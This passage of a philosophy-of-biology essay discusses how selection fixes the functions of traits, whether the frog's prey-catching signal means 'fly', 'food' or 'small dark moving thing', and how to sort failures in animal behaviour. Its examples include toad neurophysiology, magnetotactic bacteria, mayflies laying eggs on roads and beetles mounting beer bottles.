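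Fodor answered with the analogy of a telephone ringer, which is by definition something that incoming calls cause to ring. We still need an account of how they make it ring. That is fair, and biologists do give such accounts. For example, birds eat more of the moths they can see, and a heart that moves no blood leaves the brain without oxygen. Each account explains how one trait affected survival in one kind of animal. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini want a general theory of what the evolution of giraffes' necks has in common with that of spiders' webs and four-chambered hearts. Without one, they say, biology offers only natural history, a collection of separate causal stories.

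Sober thinks that they have overlooked theories of intermediate generality. His example is R. A. Fisher's 1930 model of the sex ratio. Because every offspring has one father and one mother, if 60 males and 40 females produce 120 young, the males average two offspring each and the females three. Provided that mating is random and that sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, parents who produce daughters will have more grandchildren, so there is selection for producing daughters. The model also supports the counterfactual that there would have been selection for producing sons if females had been in the majority. Sober regards such models, when carefully stated, as mathematical truths. If that disqualifies them as laws, he says, the second step of the argument is wrong, because counterfactuals don't need empirical laws. If it doesn't, the fourth step is wrong.

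Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini reply that these models show what follows from idealised assumptions and do not describe causes. They also doubt that any real law could cover such varied creatures and environments. Newton's law of gravity needs only masses and distances, however many bodies it applies to, whereas a law of fitness would need separate terms for each kind of creature and environment.

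They may be right about that, but the claim that hearts were selected for pumping does not depend on it. They accept that Napoleon lost at Waterloo because rain had made the ground too muddy for a cavalry charge, and they deny that this explanation requires any laws about mud or battles. Sober asks why the claim about hearts should require special laws if the one about Waterloo does not.

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's other main objection is that Sober's definition is circular. *It Got Eaten*, Peter Godfrey-Smith's review in the London Review of Books, uses much the same definition, on which a trait that causes reproductive success is thereby selected for. They argue that biologists explain why a trait was selected for by saying that it caused reproductive success, and that a definition can't explain anything, just as being unmarried doesn't explain why a man is a bachelor. They are right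 that the two descriptions can't explain each other if they mean the same thing. But we wanted to explain why there are hearts today. There are hearts today because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped their owners to breed, and the offspring inherited the hearts. None of this is true by definition, and a trait can also spread by chance.

A further difficulty with Sober's toy is that what a sieve selects for seems to depend on what its user wants. A prospector pans for gold to keep the large pieces, while a cook sieves flour to keep the fine ones. Sober accepts that we have to stipulate whether reaching the bottom counts as winning. If staying at the top counts instead, there has been selection for being large. Either way, the selection is for size and not for colour. Natural selection needs no such stipulation, because surviving and reproducing are what make a trait more common.

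The historical account of function can therefore survive even if Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini are right that there is no general theory of adaptation. The account requires that pumping, not thumping, helped animals with hearts succeed, and both writers grant that there are facts of this kind.

### Several descriptions of one causal path

Sober's distinction separates a cause from something that merely accompanies it. Philosophers have also used it to choose among properties that all contributed to an animal's success, for example when asking whether the frog's target is a fly, food or a small dark moving thing. In 1995, Richard Goode and Paul Griffiths called this the Target of Selection Argument and said it misuses the distinction.

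Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, illustrates the charge with the polar bear's coat, which is warm but also heavy because it is thick. Selection would have favoured a light, warm coat but not a heavy, cold one, so there was selection for warmth and only selection of weight. But selection would also have favoured a coat that was *fitness-enhancing*, meaning that it improved the bear's prospects of surviving and reproducing, even if it was not warm. It would not have favoured a warm coat that failed to enhance fitness. By the same test, then, there seems to have been selection for enhancing fitness and not for warmth. The test would give this result for every trait of every animal, so all traits would have the same function.

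Goode and Griffiths conclude that the test works only when the properties are rival explanations of the same thing. The coat's warmth and its weight are rivals, but its warmth and its enhancing fitness are not, because the coat enhanced fitness by being warm. They think the descriptions of the frog's target are compatible in the same way, and each suits a different branch of biology. An ecologist may speak of flies while a neuroanatomist speaks of small dark moving things.

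Artiga accepts that the test fails for some pairs of properties. We can't ask whether there was selection for being red or for being coloured, because nothing can be red without having a colour. But a coat can be warm without enhancing fitness, for example in a hot climate, so Artiga thinks Goode and Griffiths have not shown why the test should fail for warmth and fitness enhancement. This answers the comparison with red and coloured, but much of their point still holds. In the Arctic, the coat enhanced the bear's fitness by keeping it warm, and saying only that the coat enhanced fitness doesn't identify that effect.

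Artiga has a different objection to the Target of Selection Argument. In Sober's test, we change one property, keep everything else the same, and see whether the result changes. A small ball still reaches the bottom if we paint it red. But if flies had not been dark and moving, the frog's eye would have missed them, and if they had not been food, catching them would have done the frog no good. Either change would have made the frog's way of hunting fail, because both properties were causes of its success.

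Defenders of the argument therefore have to imagine frogs that evolved a different way of hunting, and Artiga thinks what those frogs would have done is irrelevant. Suppose flies nourish frogs by supplying a certain protein. If flies had lacked it, frogs might have evolved to catch some other animal that had it, or they might have kept catching flies and evolved to digest something else in them. Which of these would have happened could depend on whether the other animals were poisonous or too fast to catch. It is hard to see why that should affect what actual frogs are hunting.

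Comparing fitness does not settle which property was selected for, either. Martínez, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, imagines a creature called Democritus that grabs and eats anything orange and round, in a place where most such things are peaches. Suppose that out of 100 things it grabs, 80 are peaches that bring a benefit of 1 each, and 20 are something else that does 0.5 of harm each. If the mechanism is a peach detector, it has had 80 successes and 20 false alarms, for a total benefit of 80 − 10 = 70. If it is a detector of orange, round things, it has had 100 successes with an average benefit of 0.7, which also totals 70. The mechanism's contribution to fitness is the same under both descriptions because they cover the same 100 meals.

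An experimenter could put orange rubber balls in front of Democritus. It would grab them and get no nourishment, which would show that colour and shape trigger the grab, while being a peach makes the grab worthwhile. But we could know what each property contributes without knowing whether the grab is for getting round orange things, peaches or food.

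## Stating the task and what counts as success

When a frog swallows an ordinary fly, it has caught something that is small, dark and moving, is a fly, and is food. Most of the snaps that fed its ancestors also fit all three descriptions, so we can't identify the task from a list of those snaps alone. But we have to choose one description, because a statement of the task also determines which snaps count as successes, and each description gives a different rule for success.

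The table shows where they differ when the frog hits and swallows its target. "Food" here means something that nourishes a frog without poisoning it.

| If the task is to catch | Ordinary fly | Pellet | Poisonous fly | Edible beetle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a small dark moving thing | success | success | success | success |
| a fly | success | failure | success | failure |
| food | success | failure | failure | success |

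Watching a frog eat ordinary flies can't tell us whether its task is to catch flies or to catch small dark moving things, because each fly it catches counts as a success either way. If the task is to catch small dark moving things, the frog fails only when it misses. If the task is to catch flies, catching a beetle is also a failure, even though the beetle feeds the frog just as well. Jerry Fodor, who made the example famous among philosophers, assumed for simplicity that flies and small dark moving things always went together where frogs evolved. But if the ancestors of real frogs lived partly on beetles, then beetles also helped to preserve the snap, and "fly" is too narrow a description of its target.

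Philosophers have mostly argued about the signal inside the frog, and only indirectly about the snap. The two can have different success conditions. If a frog sees a real fly but misses it, the signal was right but the snap failed. An argument about what the signal means may therefore have no bearing on the snap's task.

### What the consumer needed

Millikan starts with the signal's consumer, the machinery that aims and shoots out the frog's tongue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her theory has us take the past occasions when this machinery helped to spread machinery of its kind, and ask what the signal had to correspond to then. It had to correspond to food where the frog snapped, since neither light reflected from a fly nor an image on the retina ever nourished a frog. Millikan concludes that the signal means there is frog food at a certain place. The signal need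 not be reliable, as long as it was right often enough for frogs to benefit.

Millikan gives the same kind of answer for certain ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets line up with magnetic north and so direct the bacteria down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead them up to their deaths. Dretske thought it unclear whether the bacteria had then made a mistake, since the magnets' function might be to indicate the local magnetic field, which they had done. Millikan replied that the mechanisms that use the magnets can do their job only if the magnets point towards less oxygen, whether or not that is north.

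Looking to the consumer is not enough, because we could also describe the frog's motor system as steering the frog towards small dark moving things. Millikan's theory depends mainly on which conditions explain the consumer's past successes, and there are many. Millikan excludes some, such as oxygen and gravity, because they stay the same whether or not the signal occurs, but others vary. For example, a meal did an ancestral frog no good if the fly carried a disease or a crow was standing nearby.

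Bergman quotes a similar example from Neander about male hoverflies, which chase passing females. A chase left descendants only when the female was fertile and lived long enough to lay eggs, and the eggs hatched into fertile young. If the content of the male's signal includes all these conditions, he misperceives whenever he chases an infertile female or one that a bat is about to eat.

Papineau tries to avoid this by counting only what the consumer does without help from other systems. He takes the function of the frog's consumer to be catching flying insects. Bergman objects that the frog has no other system for keeping out poisonous insects, so "catching flying insects that are not poisonous" seems just as good. Bergman's version works well as a statement of the snap's task, because a snap that brings in poison has gone wrong. The crow is different, because a frog can get its food and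 then be killed by a crow. The diseased fly lies between these two cases, and it is hard to say exactly where to draw the line.

Paul Pietroski invented a creature, the kimu, to show how strange Millikan's theory can be. Kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that occurs when they see red. These kimu enjoy seeing red, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means that there are fewer snorf this way, and nothing in a kimu's brain represents red. Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it will eagerly approach a crowd of snorf if someone plants a red flag among them.

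Millikan accepts this result, because the properties that cause a signal need not be the ones it represents. Otherwise a tortoise could hardly think of something as food, since nobody can see that a thing is nutritious. Many readers will still side with Pietroski about what the kimu sees, but it is much easier to accept that the climb is for getting away from snorfs, because selection favoured it for that effect. Whatever it has in mind, a kimu that climbs towards a red flag and meets a snorf at the top has failed at that task.

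### What the producer responds to

Neander starts from the signal's producer, the visual system. On this account, a visual system responds to something when that thing causes it to enter a certain state, and responding in this way can be its function. Selection can favour only a sensitivity that some ancestor had, and no frog's eye has ever been sensitive to nourishment. Selection favoured the eye's response to a certain look, so the signal means that something small, dark and moving is there. A frog that snaps at a pellet has therefore seen correctly. The signal can still be false, for example when brain damage makes a frog try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own legs.

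Neander relies on experiments that Jörg-Peter Ewert and colleagues began in the early 1960s, which Ewert describes in *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads*. The researchers moved black shapes in a circle around a common toad, against a white background, and counted how often the toad turned towards them. A thin stripe that moved lengthwise, as a worm does, set off hunting. The same stripe moving crosswise, which the laboratory called an "antiworm", did not. The response depended on the stripe's orientation relative to its movement, so a horizontal stripe became an antiworm when it moved up or down. Tadpoles, which are vegetarian, don't make this distinction, but toads make it after metamorphosis without any experience of catching prey.

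The team then looked for nerve cells that made the same distinction. They found none in the retina, but did find some in the optic tectum, a part of the midbrain that receives signals from the eye. They recorded from these cells, called T5.2, in toads that were free to move. When a worm-like stripe entered the part of the visual field that a cell covered, the cell's firing rose steeply, and just after the peak the toad turned towards the stripe. An antiworm of the same size produced only one or two impulses, and the toad stayed still. When the team electrically stimulated the layer that contains these cells, the toad hunted as though prey were present.

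The selectivity comes from two opposing inputs. Some cells in the tectum excite the T5.2 cells, while cells in a neighbouring region, the pretectal thalamus, inhibit them. Some cells there respond best to large objects and to objects extended across their direction of movement, so an antiworm triggers the inhibition and a worm mostly does not. When the team destroyed part of this region, both the T5.2 cells and the toad stopped distinguishing worms from antiworms. Any moving object then set off hunting, and the toad no longer fled from threats.

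Collier (2018), in *Seeing Past Causes*, explains why Neander finds these results telling. If we want to know how the toad's visual circuit works, the right description of what its cells pick out is "worm-like", not "prey". A distasteful red earthworm, *Eisenia foetida*, makes T5.2 cells fire and the toad attack, although toads don't normally eat it, which makes it a real and milder version of the poisonous fly. The circuit handles this worm exactly as it handles an edible one, so we can't explain how it works by saying that it detects prey.

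The scientists use both descriptions. Wang and Arbib (1991), who modelled the toad's visual system, wrote that a firing T5.2 cell signals a worm-like stimulus. Ewert thinks the cells are more likely prey detectors, though he admits that "worm detectors" is a tempting name, because they fire according to how well an object fits the category that toads treat as prey. That category includes beetles, woodlice and millipedes as well as worms. This is weak evidence for either side, because none of them chose these words to settle a philosophical dispute.

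One objection to Neander is that the signal also has even closer causes, such as the pattern of light on the retina. Neander replies that the visual system responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, and never the other way round. Bergman notes that several philosophers think this reply fails.

Neander also argues that it would be odd to say that a frog has made an error when its visual system is working as it should. That is a fair point about the signal, but a behaviour can fail without any part of the animal malfunctioning, just as nearly every sperm fails to fertilise an egg.

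Two further findings favour describing the toad's task as getting food rather than catching worm-like things. Hand-fed toads lose some of their preference for worm-like shapes, and inactivating a brain region involved in learning restores it. If the task were to catch worm-like things, a few meals would have changed it, whereas "get food" fits the toad before and after. Toads also stop responding to a worm-like object that keeps appearing. Wang and Ewert, in *Configurational pattern discrimination in toads*, suggest that this may save a toad from repeatedly approaching leaves that move in the wind. Such leaves have the right look and movement, and it is hard to see why giving up on them would be useful unless approaching them wasted effort.

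### Does "food" merely make a neater explanation?

Shea reaches a similar answer to Millikan's by comparing explanations. The frog's signal correlates with both little black things in front of the frog and nutritious flying objects. We could use either correlation to explain why the snap has persisted. If we start from little black things, we have to add that most of them in the frog's surroundings are nutritious. The first correlation's role in the explanation is therefore *mediated* by a further correlation. If we start from nutritious flying objects, we need no such addition, and the role is *unmediated*. For Shea, a signal represents the condition whose correlation with it plays an unmediated role in explaining how the system performs its task function.

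Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, objects that this rule depends on the theorist's taste. Flies, small dark moving things and nutritious flying objects all cause the signal, and the frog exploits its correlation with each of them. The correlation with nutritious objects is not objectively more direct than the others. An explanation that uses it is shorter and easier to follow, but only because we have already said we want to explain how the frog gets nutrients. Egan thinks a theory meant to show how meaning arises from natural facts can't rely on our preference for simple explanations.

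Shea had already answered in the book that scientific explanations depend on objective causal relations, and that his theory may use them as other sciences do. Egan grants that the relations are objective but complains that there are too many of them. In a later reply, Shea says that his rule selects between them according to which conditions caused the behaviour to persist. Catching flies helps a frog survive because they are nutritious, and their being black makes no difference. Similarly, an object's volume may go with its mass, but it is the mass that tips the scales. The explanation that mentions nutrition is also easier to follow, but Shea says that this isn't what fixes the content.

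Shea's point holds only if we take it as given that the frog snaps at a certain place and then ask what made the snap worthwhile. The frog has to see a fly before it can catch it, but once we take the snap as given, the target's colour makes no difference. Its nutrients still matter, and so does its size, because the frog has to swallow it. Egan could object that taking the snap as given is itself a choice. That is a serious worry for a theory of what the signal means, but it is less serious for the task of the snap, because asking what a snap has to achieve already assumes that there is one.

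Egan also doubts that we need the notion of representation. On Egan's view, we can explain how a frog feeds itself by describing its internal states, what they correlate with and what they cause, and saying that a state represents food is just a convenient shorthand. Shea answers that such correlations don't explain why only some of the outcomes an animal reliably brings about are successes, since that depends on what stabilised the behaviour. Someone who accepts Egan's view can agree with Shea on this, and say that the snap is for getting food while still treating talk of what the frog's brain represents as shorthand. Egan takes getting nutrients as the task and asks only what follows about the signal.

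### Leaving the signal's meaning open

Some philosophers think that nobody has found the one correct content of the frog's signal because it doesn't have one. Dennett sees no problem in this, and Papineau accepts it for creatures that lack separate beliefs and desires. Bergman, who has defended the view at length, orders the candidate contents from means to ends. The frog tracks small dark moving things in order to track flies, and tracks flies in order to track food. The later a candidate comes in this series, the less likely it is to be true when the signal occurs, but the greater the benefit when it is. For Democritus, the creature that grabs anything orange and round, "orange round thing" is true at every grab, whereas "peach" is true less often, but the creature benefits whenever it is.

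Bergman argues that this indeterminacy is harmless because it has limits. Nobody proposes that the signal means a pellet or a distant helicopter. If a sentence were indeterminate between "there is a fly over there" and "there is a small dark moving thing over there", a talking frog that heard it could still decide what to do. He also argues that the philosophers involved disagree even about which answer a good theory should give. Some expect content to make sense of what the animal does, and others expect it to match what the animal can tell apart. He thinks the best explanation is that the signal has several contents, each useful for a different purpose.

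Bergman first compared this with the vagueness of words like "bald". Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, drops the comparison as probably mistaken but keeps the main claim. Each candidate sets its own standard, and a signal may meet some of these standards but not others. When a pellet sets off a frog's signal, something small and dark is present, as it was when such signals helped ancestral frogs feed, but the pellet isn't food.

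In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga is less willing to accept indeterminacy. He discusses nerve cells that a dragonfly uses to intercept its prey, which it catches about 95% of the time. Scientists may disagree about whether these cells represent prey, a small target or a black dot, but they are reluctant to say that there is no answer. Accepting indeterminacy here might also mean accepting it for many states of the human brain. Saying that the cells represent every candidate at once doesn't help either, since nobody wants to attribute to a dragonfly the content "black, small, nutritious, non-poisoned, fitness-enhancing mosquito". Bergman's version avoids this particular problem by keeping the contents separate.

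Long disagreement is weak evidence that a question has no answer, at least in philosophy. But Collier offers a more specific reason to accept two contents for the toad's signal: they answer different questions. "Worm-like" helps explain how the visual circuit works, and "prey" helps explain why hunting is appropriate when the circuit responds. On this view, both sides are right about something, and we lose little by leaving the meaning of the signal open.

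To count successes, we have to state the task more precisely. Someone scoring a frog's snaps has to decide whether a snap at a pellet counts as a success. The history gives us a reason to count it as a failure, because pellets and other inedible specks did nothing to keep the snap in existence. Shea concedes that a narrower question may remain open, namely whether the frog survived because its meal was a fly or because it was a nutritious flying object. Millikan (2021), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, likewise accepts that it is often somewhat indeterminate what selection or learning has selected for, but holds that this indeterminacy is local and usually stays within narrow limits.

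### How far along the chain of ends?

Even when we have settled on food, we have to decide where the task ends. The frog catches an insect in order to eat it, eats in order to survive, and survives in order to reproduce. Neander showed how general this problem is with the example of a gene in an antelope:

1. The gene changed the shape of the antelope's haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood.
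2. The new haemoglobin took up more oxygen.
3. The antelope could therefore move to higher ground.
4. There it found richer pasture in summer.
5. It was better nourished, so it resisted disease, escaped predators and attracted mates more successfully.
6. It was therefore more likely to survive and reproduce.

Each effect of the new haemoglobin, from the extra oxygen to the extra offspring, helped it spread. None was a side effect like the thump of a heart. By the selected-effect definition, then, all of them seem to belong to its function. More evidence about the antelope's past would not rule any of them out, because we already have the whole causal story and are asking how much of it to include in the function.

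Papineau's test helps here, although he proposed it for a different purpose. The haemoglobin takes up oxygen without help from the legs or the stomach. The antelope also needs legs to climb a hill, and teeth and a gut to live off the grass. "Take up more oxygen" therefore describes the haemoglobin's own contribution, while much of the rest of the animal also contributes to the later effects. If a drought kills the grass on the high ground, the antelope goes hungry even though nothing is wrong with its blood.

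The last effect on the list is the least useful statement of the task. Like "enhancing fitness" for the polar bear's coat, it would fit every trait that selection has favoured. It also makes success depend on events that have little to do with the behaviour. If a frog ate well all summer but died before finding a mate, every snap would count as a failure.

A description of the task can also stop too early. If the snap's task were only to shoot out the tongue, a frog that missed every fly would always succeed. Bergman's account of a successful snap has eight steps, from a speck crossing the frog's field of vision to the frog digesting an insect and having a better chance of breeding. The snap's contribution ends at about the sixth step, when the frog has caught and swallowed the speck. But we need the later steps to say what the frog has to swallow. Swallowing helped earlier frogs only when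 digestion followed, so the task is to take in food, not just a speck.

This gives a workable place to stop, though it may not be the only correct one. A physiologist who studies the frog's tongue might count every capture as a success, while an ecologist might count only the meals the frog digests. They can agree about what happened at each step, and they won't contradict each other as long as they say which step they are counting. Price has proposed principles meant to pick out a single correct function for every trait, but Berent Enç doubted that they succeed.

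### What to write down

A usable task statement specifies the outcome, the conditions in which the behaviour is supposed to produce it, and the cases that count as failures. For the frog, the outcome is that food enters its stomach.

The conditions matter because no behaviour produces its outcome everywhere. Snapping never brought in food that kept still, so we shouldn't count it as a failure of the snap when a frog ignores a dead fly. We should limit the task to catching moving prey within reach of the tongue, in surroundings where enough small moving things are edible for snapping to be worthwhile. A laboratory full of pellets is outside that range, so we shouldn't use it to judge how well frogs usually do, although a swallowed pellet still isn't a success.

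Some cases fall near the edge of the range. Bergman, following Martínez, considers a speck that moves too fast for any frog to catch. The frog's signal still occurs, but no ancestor ever fed on anything that fast, so past successes don't determine exactly what the signal should correspond to. The snap is easier to score, because it brings in no food. Ewert's toads are a real case. When a white stripe moves like a worm against a black background, a toad snaps at the trailing end and usually closes its mouth behind the stripe. When the stripe is black on white, the toad snaps at the leading end, which is how it catches a moving worm. If the white stripe had been a pale worm on dark soil, the toad would have failed under every description in the table.

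Listing the failures separately is useful because people can agree on the name of an outcome but disagree about what it includes. Two people may both write "catch prey" and discover only when they have to score the same attack that one of them counts the distasteful red earthworm as prey and the other does not.

The full statement for the frog might then be as follows. When a small moving thing comes within reach, the snap is for getting food into the stomach. The snap succeeds if it brings in a beetle, even if a crow eats the frog a minute later, and fails if the tongue misses or brings in a pellet or a poisonous fly.

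## Sorting failures in animal behaviour

National Geographic (2013) published a photograph of a Cuban tree frog trying to eat a Christmas light. If the frog's attack is for getting food, it failed, but we can't tell from the photograph what went wrong. The frog may have a damaged brain, it may be healthy and have met one odd object, or it may live in a garden where most small glowing things are now bulbs. Each explanation leads to a different prediction about the frog's next attack and different advice for anyone who wants to help it.

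### Four cases that can look alike

To sort failures, we need to know how the behaviour succeeded in the past. Withrington, in *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication*, uses Millikan's term *normal conditions* for the circumstances that were present in those past successes and help to explain them. When a frog snaps at a small moving thing, one normal condition is that the thing is edible. Normal conditions can be rare, since even a behaviour that rarely succeeds has them.

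| Case | Mechanism | Normal conditions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken mechanism | damaged or badly formed | present | not achieved |
| Stray cue | sound | missing this time, though the cue is still a good guide | not achieved |
| Changed environment | sound | often missing, so the cue is no longer a good guide | not achieved |
| Lucky success | broken, or sound but in the wrong conditions | may be missing | achieved by some other route |

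A healthy frog can miss an ordinary fly, and such a miss needs no special diagnosis. Impairment and an unusual environment can also occur together, as when a half-blind frog lives among Christmas lights.

The best test for a broken mechanism is to put the animal in surroundings like those where its ancestors succeeded. A sound frog will catch flies there about as well as other frogs do, whereas Ewert's toads with damage to the pretectal thalamus would still hunt anything that moved. To distinguish a stray cue from a changed environment, we have to survey the habitat, because the animal may behave identically in both cases. We count how many of the things that now trigger the behaviour are of the same kind as those that used to trigger it, though no exact number separates the two cases.

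Lucky success is easy to overlook because people rarely investigate a behaviour that seems to work. Suppose a mayfly lays her eggs on a road and a cloudburst washes them into a stream. The eggs have reached water, so she has met the success condition. But the cloudburst did what her search for water normally does, and she would probably fail on the next dry evening. We can detect luck by repeating the situation with small changes.

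### Whether a broken part can still have a task

In *Malfunctions* (2000), the philosopher Paul Sheldon Davies argued that selected-effect theories have no room for broken mechanisms. Applied to hearts, the argument runs as follows:

1. A heart has the function of pumping only if it belongs to a type that selection favoured for pumping.
2. Selection favoured hearts that could pump, so the favoured type contains only hearts with that ability.
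3. A heart too badly formed to pump lacks the ability, so it does not belong to the type.
4. It therefore does not have the function of pumping, and can't be failing at it.

If Davies is right, these theories lose what Millikan considers their main advantage. Godfrey-Smith's definition looks especially vulnerable to this objection, because it refers to a property that members of a family share, such as the shape of a feather. A feather that grew without that shape might not belong to the family.

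The usual reply rejects the second step. A malformed heart is a heart by descent, because it grew by the same inherited process that built the hearts of the animal's ancestors. But if descent were enough, the naked mole rat's eyes would still be for seeing, because they descend from eyes that could see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a procedure from Karen Neander and Alex Rosenberg that handles both cases. We first trace a part's line of inheritance, then divide it wherever selection for a given effect started or stopped. The mole rat's eyes belong to a stretch of the line where selection for sight has ended. Selection for flight continues in the swallow's line, so a swallow's malformed wing is for flying and is defective.

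Neander and Rosenberg devised this procedure to answer a charge of circularity, namely that we need to know a part's type to find its function and its function to find its type. It also answers Davies's objection, because it does not depend on whether the part works. The standard is only descriptive, so calling a heart defective implies nothing about what ought to happen.

The causal history of a learned behaviour lies within a single animal's life. If a rat learns to press a lever and a brain injury then makes its paw fall short, the movement is a failed press because it still comes from the connections that earlier rewards strengthened. If the injury had instead destroyed those connections and produced an unrelated twitch, the twitch would not be a failed press.

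### Bacteria in the wrong hemisphere

Magnetotactic bacteria, ocean bacteria with tiny internal magnets, give an example of each case. The Earth's magnetic field slopes down towards the north in the northern hemisphere and towards the south in the southern. As *Flagella and Swimming Behavior of Marine Magnetotactic Bacteria* (2020) explains, northern bacteria mostly swim north and southern bacteria mostly swim south, which should take both down to water with less oxygen.

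In *Misrepresentation* (1986), Dretske imagined moving a southern bacterium to the North Atlantic. It would still swim towards magnetic south, but this would now take it up into oxygen-rich surface water, which is poisonous to it. Its magnets would work perfectly, but following them was worthwhile only because magnetic south was also down, and that would not be true anywhere in its new surroundings. This is therefore a changed environment, even though it was the bacterium that moved.

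If a southern bacterium in its home waters swims up because of a nearby bar magnet, it is responding to a stray cue and will head down again once someone removes the magnet. A bacterium that never grew its magnetic crystals has a broken mechanism. A southern bacterium moved to the North Atlantic swims down to safety if a nearby bar magnet reverses the local field, but this is a lucky success, because two disturbances have cancelled out. Someone who saw only the direction of swimming could not tell these cases apart. If we returned all three bacteria to southern waters with no magnet nearby, only the one without crystals would have trouble finding its way down.

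Dretske could assume that magnetic bacteria in the Northern Hemisphere swim north, because earlier researchers had reported that over 99% of them did. Simmons (2006), in *South-Seeking Magnetotactic Bacteria in the Northern Hemisphere*, reported an exception. In July 2004, the research team took water from Salt Pond, a small marine basin in Massachusetts, and watched which way the bacteria swam in a drop under the microscope. More than 90% of one kind, nicknamed the "barbell", swam south, as did nearly all of a small rod-shaped kind. Other magnetic bacteria from the same water swam north.

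The team saw south-seeking populations this dense only once. In the summer of 2005, south-seekers averaged 12% of the magnetic bacteria in the samples less depleted of oxygen and 1.3% in the rest, where the chemistry was less like that of surface water.

None of the four cases fits the barbells well. A defect is unlikely to affect nine-tenths of a population with tens of thousands of cells in each millilitre. The pond contained no known stray magnet, and the bacteria were in their home hemisphere. So many bacteria are also unlikely to thrive by luck. More likely, biologists had misunderstood how the behaviour works. Simmons points out that a drop of water in a laboratory contains far more oxygen than these bacteria usually encounter, so they may swim differently in the pond.

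*Magnetotactic advantage in stable sediment by long-term observations of magnetotactic bacteria* (2022) describes how one-way swimmers use oxygen and magnetism together. When oxygen is above an upper threshold, a cell swims in one direction along the magnetic field, and it keeps that direction until oxygen falls below a lower threshold. A test at a single, very high oxygen level therefore shows only part of what the cell does.

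Swimming north was only a means to the task, and the pond suggests that even "swim down" may be the wrong description of the task for barbells. "Reach water with a suitable amount of oxygen" fits them better, though nobody has shown how swimming south would help. The older explanation still has support in other cases. *Directional matching of swimming polarity provides a competitive advantage during bacterial magneto-aerotaxis* (2026) reports that bacteria with the matching swimming direction outcompete others. When most of a flourishing population seems to be failing at a task, we should check our description of the task before concluding that the organisms are defective.

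### Mayflies on the road

In an *evolutionary trap*, a sudden change, usually caused by humans, makes an animal's response to a once reliable cue harmful. If the response is a choice of where to live or breed, biologists call the trap an *ecological trap*. Most of these traps are cases of a changed environment. A few field studies have established in detail which cue the animals follow.

Mayflies grow up in water, and the adults live only long enough to breed. In *Why Do Mayflies Lay Their Eggs en Masse on Dry Asphalt Roads*, Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998) studied swarms beside a mountain creek near Budapest. Females of several species laid their eggs on a dry road a few metres from the water, in packets of 6,000 to 9,000, and all the eggs died.

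The researchers suspected that the cue was polarised light. Light is polarised when its waves vibrate mostly in one plane. Water and smooth, dark asphalt both reflect light that is partly polarised in the horizontal plane. The team laid sheets of different materials on the road, shuffled their positions, and counted the mayflies that landed on a small square of each in 30 seconds. On one evening in May 1996, fourteen counts of one species totalled 530 landings on shiny black plastic, 10 on shiny white plastic and 4 on aluminium foil. Light reflected from the black plastic was 55% polarised, compared with 31% for dry asphalt, 8% for the white plastic and 3% for the foil.

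The mayflies might instead have been attracted to the darkness of the black plastic, so the team tried matt black cloth, which is about as dark but polarises light by only 9%. Over 24 counts on an evening in 1997, 651 mayflies landed on the plastic and 29 on the cloth. The sheets did not differ in temperature. When the researchers held the plastic upright, which turned the polarisation vertical, the mayflies ignored it. The swarm followed the plastic when the researchers kept it flat and moved it slowly.

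These results also make a broken mechanism unlikely. The swarms responded to polarised light as water-seeking insects should, and many females still laid in the creek. Once breeding was over for the evening, mayflies settled to rest on all the sheets alike, so the black plastic attracted them only while they were looking for water. The road is a lasting part of their surroundings, and the connection between polarised light and water had changed.

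Changing the surface can remove the trap without changing the insect. *Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution* (2020) describes solar panel covers that copy the fine texture of rose petals. In field tests, horseflies and a species of mayfly found these covers almost entirely unattractive, unlike smooth ones. That a new texture was enough to prevent the attraction suggests that the insects were not defective.

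### Beetles on bottles, and how common traps are

There is much less evidence about jewel beetles. The biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz noticed male beetles trying to mate with discarded beer bottles in Western Australia. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) recounts a test they published in 1983. They set four short brown beer bottles, known as stubbies, on open ground, and within half an hour two of them had attracted beetles. Six males mounted the bottles in all, and none left until the researchers removed it. One male stayed on while ants bit its genitals.

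Female beetles are large, golden brown and covered in small dimples. The stubbies were also golden brown, with rows of little bumps near the base. The bottles had long been dry, so beer was not the attraction. Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize WINNER* reports that wine bottles of a different brown attracted no beetles, which suggests that colour mattered, but the test did not separate the effect of colour from that of the bumps. We can be more confident that the males failed at their task, since mating with a bottle cannot produce offspring. The stubbies count as a changed environment if they were common enough in the beetles' habitat, and as stray cues if they were not. Scientific American notes that nobody had studied whether the bottles harmed the population.

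Robertson and Hutto (2006), in *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*, set three requirements for demonstrating an ecological trap. Animals must prefer one habitat or like two equally, survival or reproduction must differ between the habitats, and the animals must do worse in the one they prefer, or in one of the two they like equally. Of 45 papers presented or cited as evidence of traps, only five met all three requirements. Most failed the first, often because researchers had inferred preference from the number of animals in each habitat. Such counts can mislead because a poor habitat may be crowded with animals that stronger rivals have driven out of a better one.

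The mayfly study was one of the five. Robertson and Hutto claim that a road can attract mayflies more than a stream does. The sheets support that less well than they support the role of polarised light, because Kriska and colleagues laid them on the road and compared them with one another, not with the creek. Ten years later, the review *Ecological traps* (2016) noted that researchers had still mostly studied a few habitat patches close together, which is too narrow a basis for judging what traps do to whole populations.

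Even a well-established cue may not affect related insects in the same way. Dragonflies also use polarised light to find water, and earlier experiments found that crude oil attracts and kills them. In *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies*, Sandoval-Granillo, Ensaldo-Cárdenas and colleagues (2026) put out four trays at each of 20 sites in western Mexico. Two trays polarised light strongly and two weakly, and one of each pair held water. They recorded 136 insects, 130 of them male. Most local species showed no attraction to the trays, and there was no strong evidence that polarisation or water drew the species that did visit.

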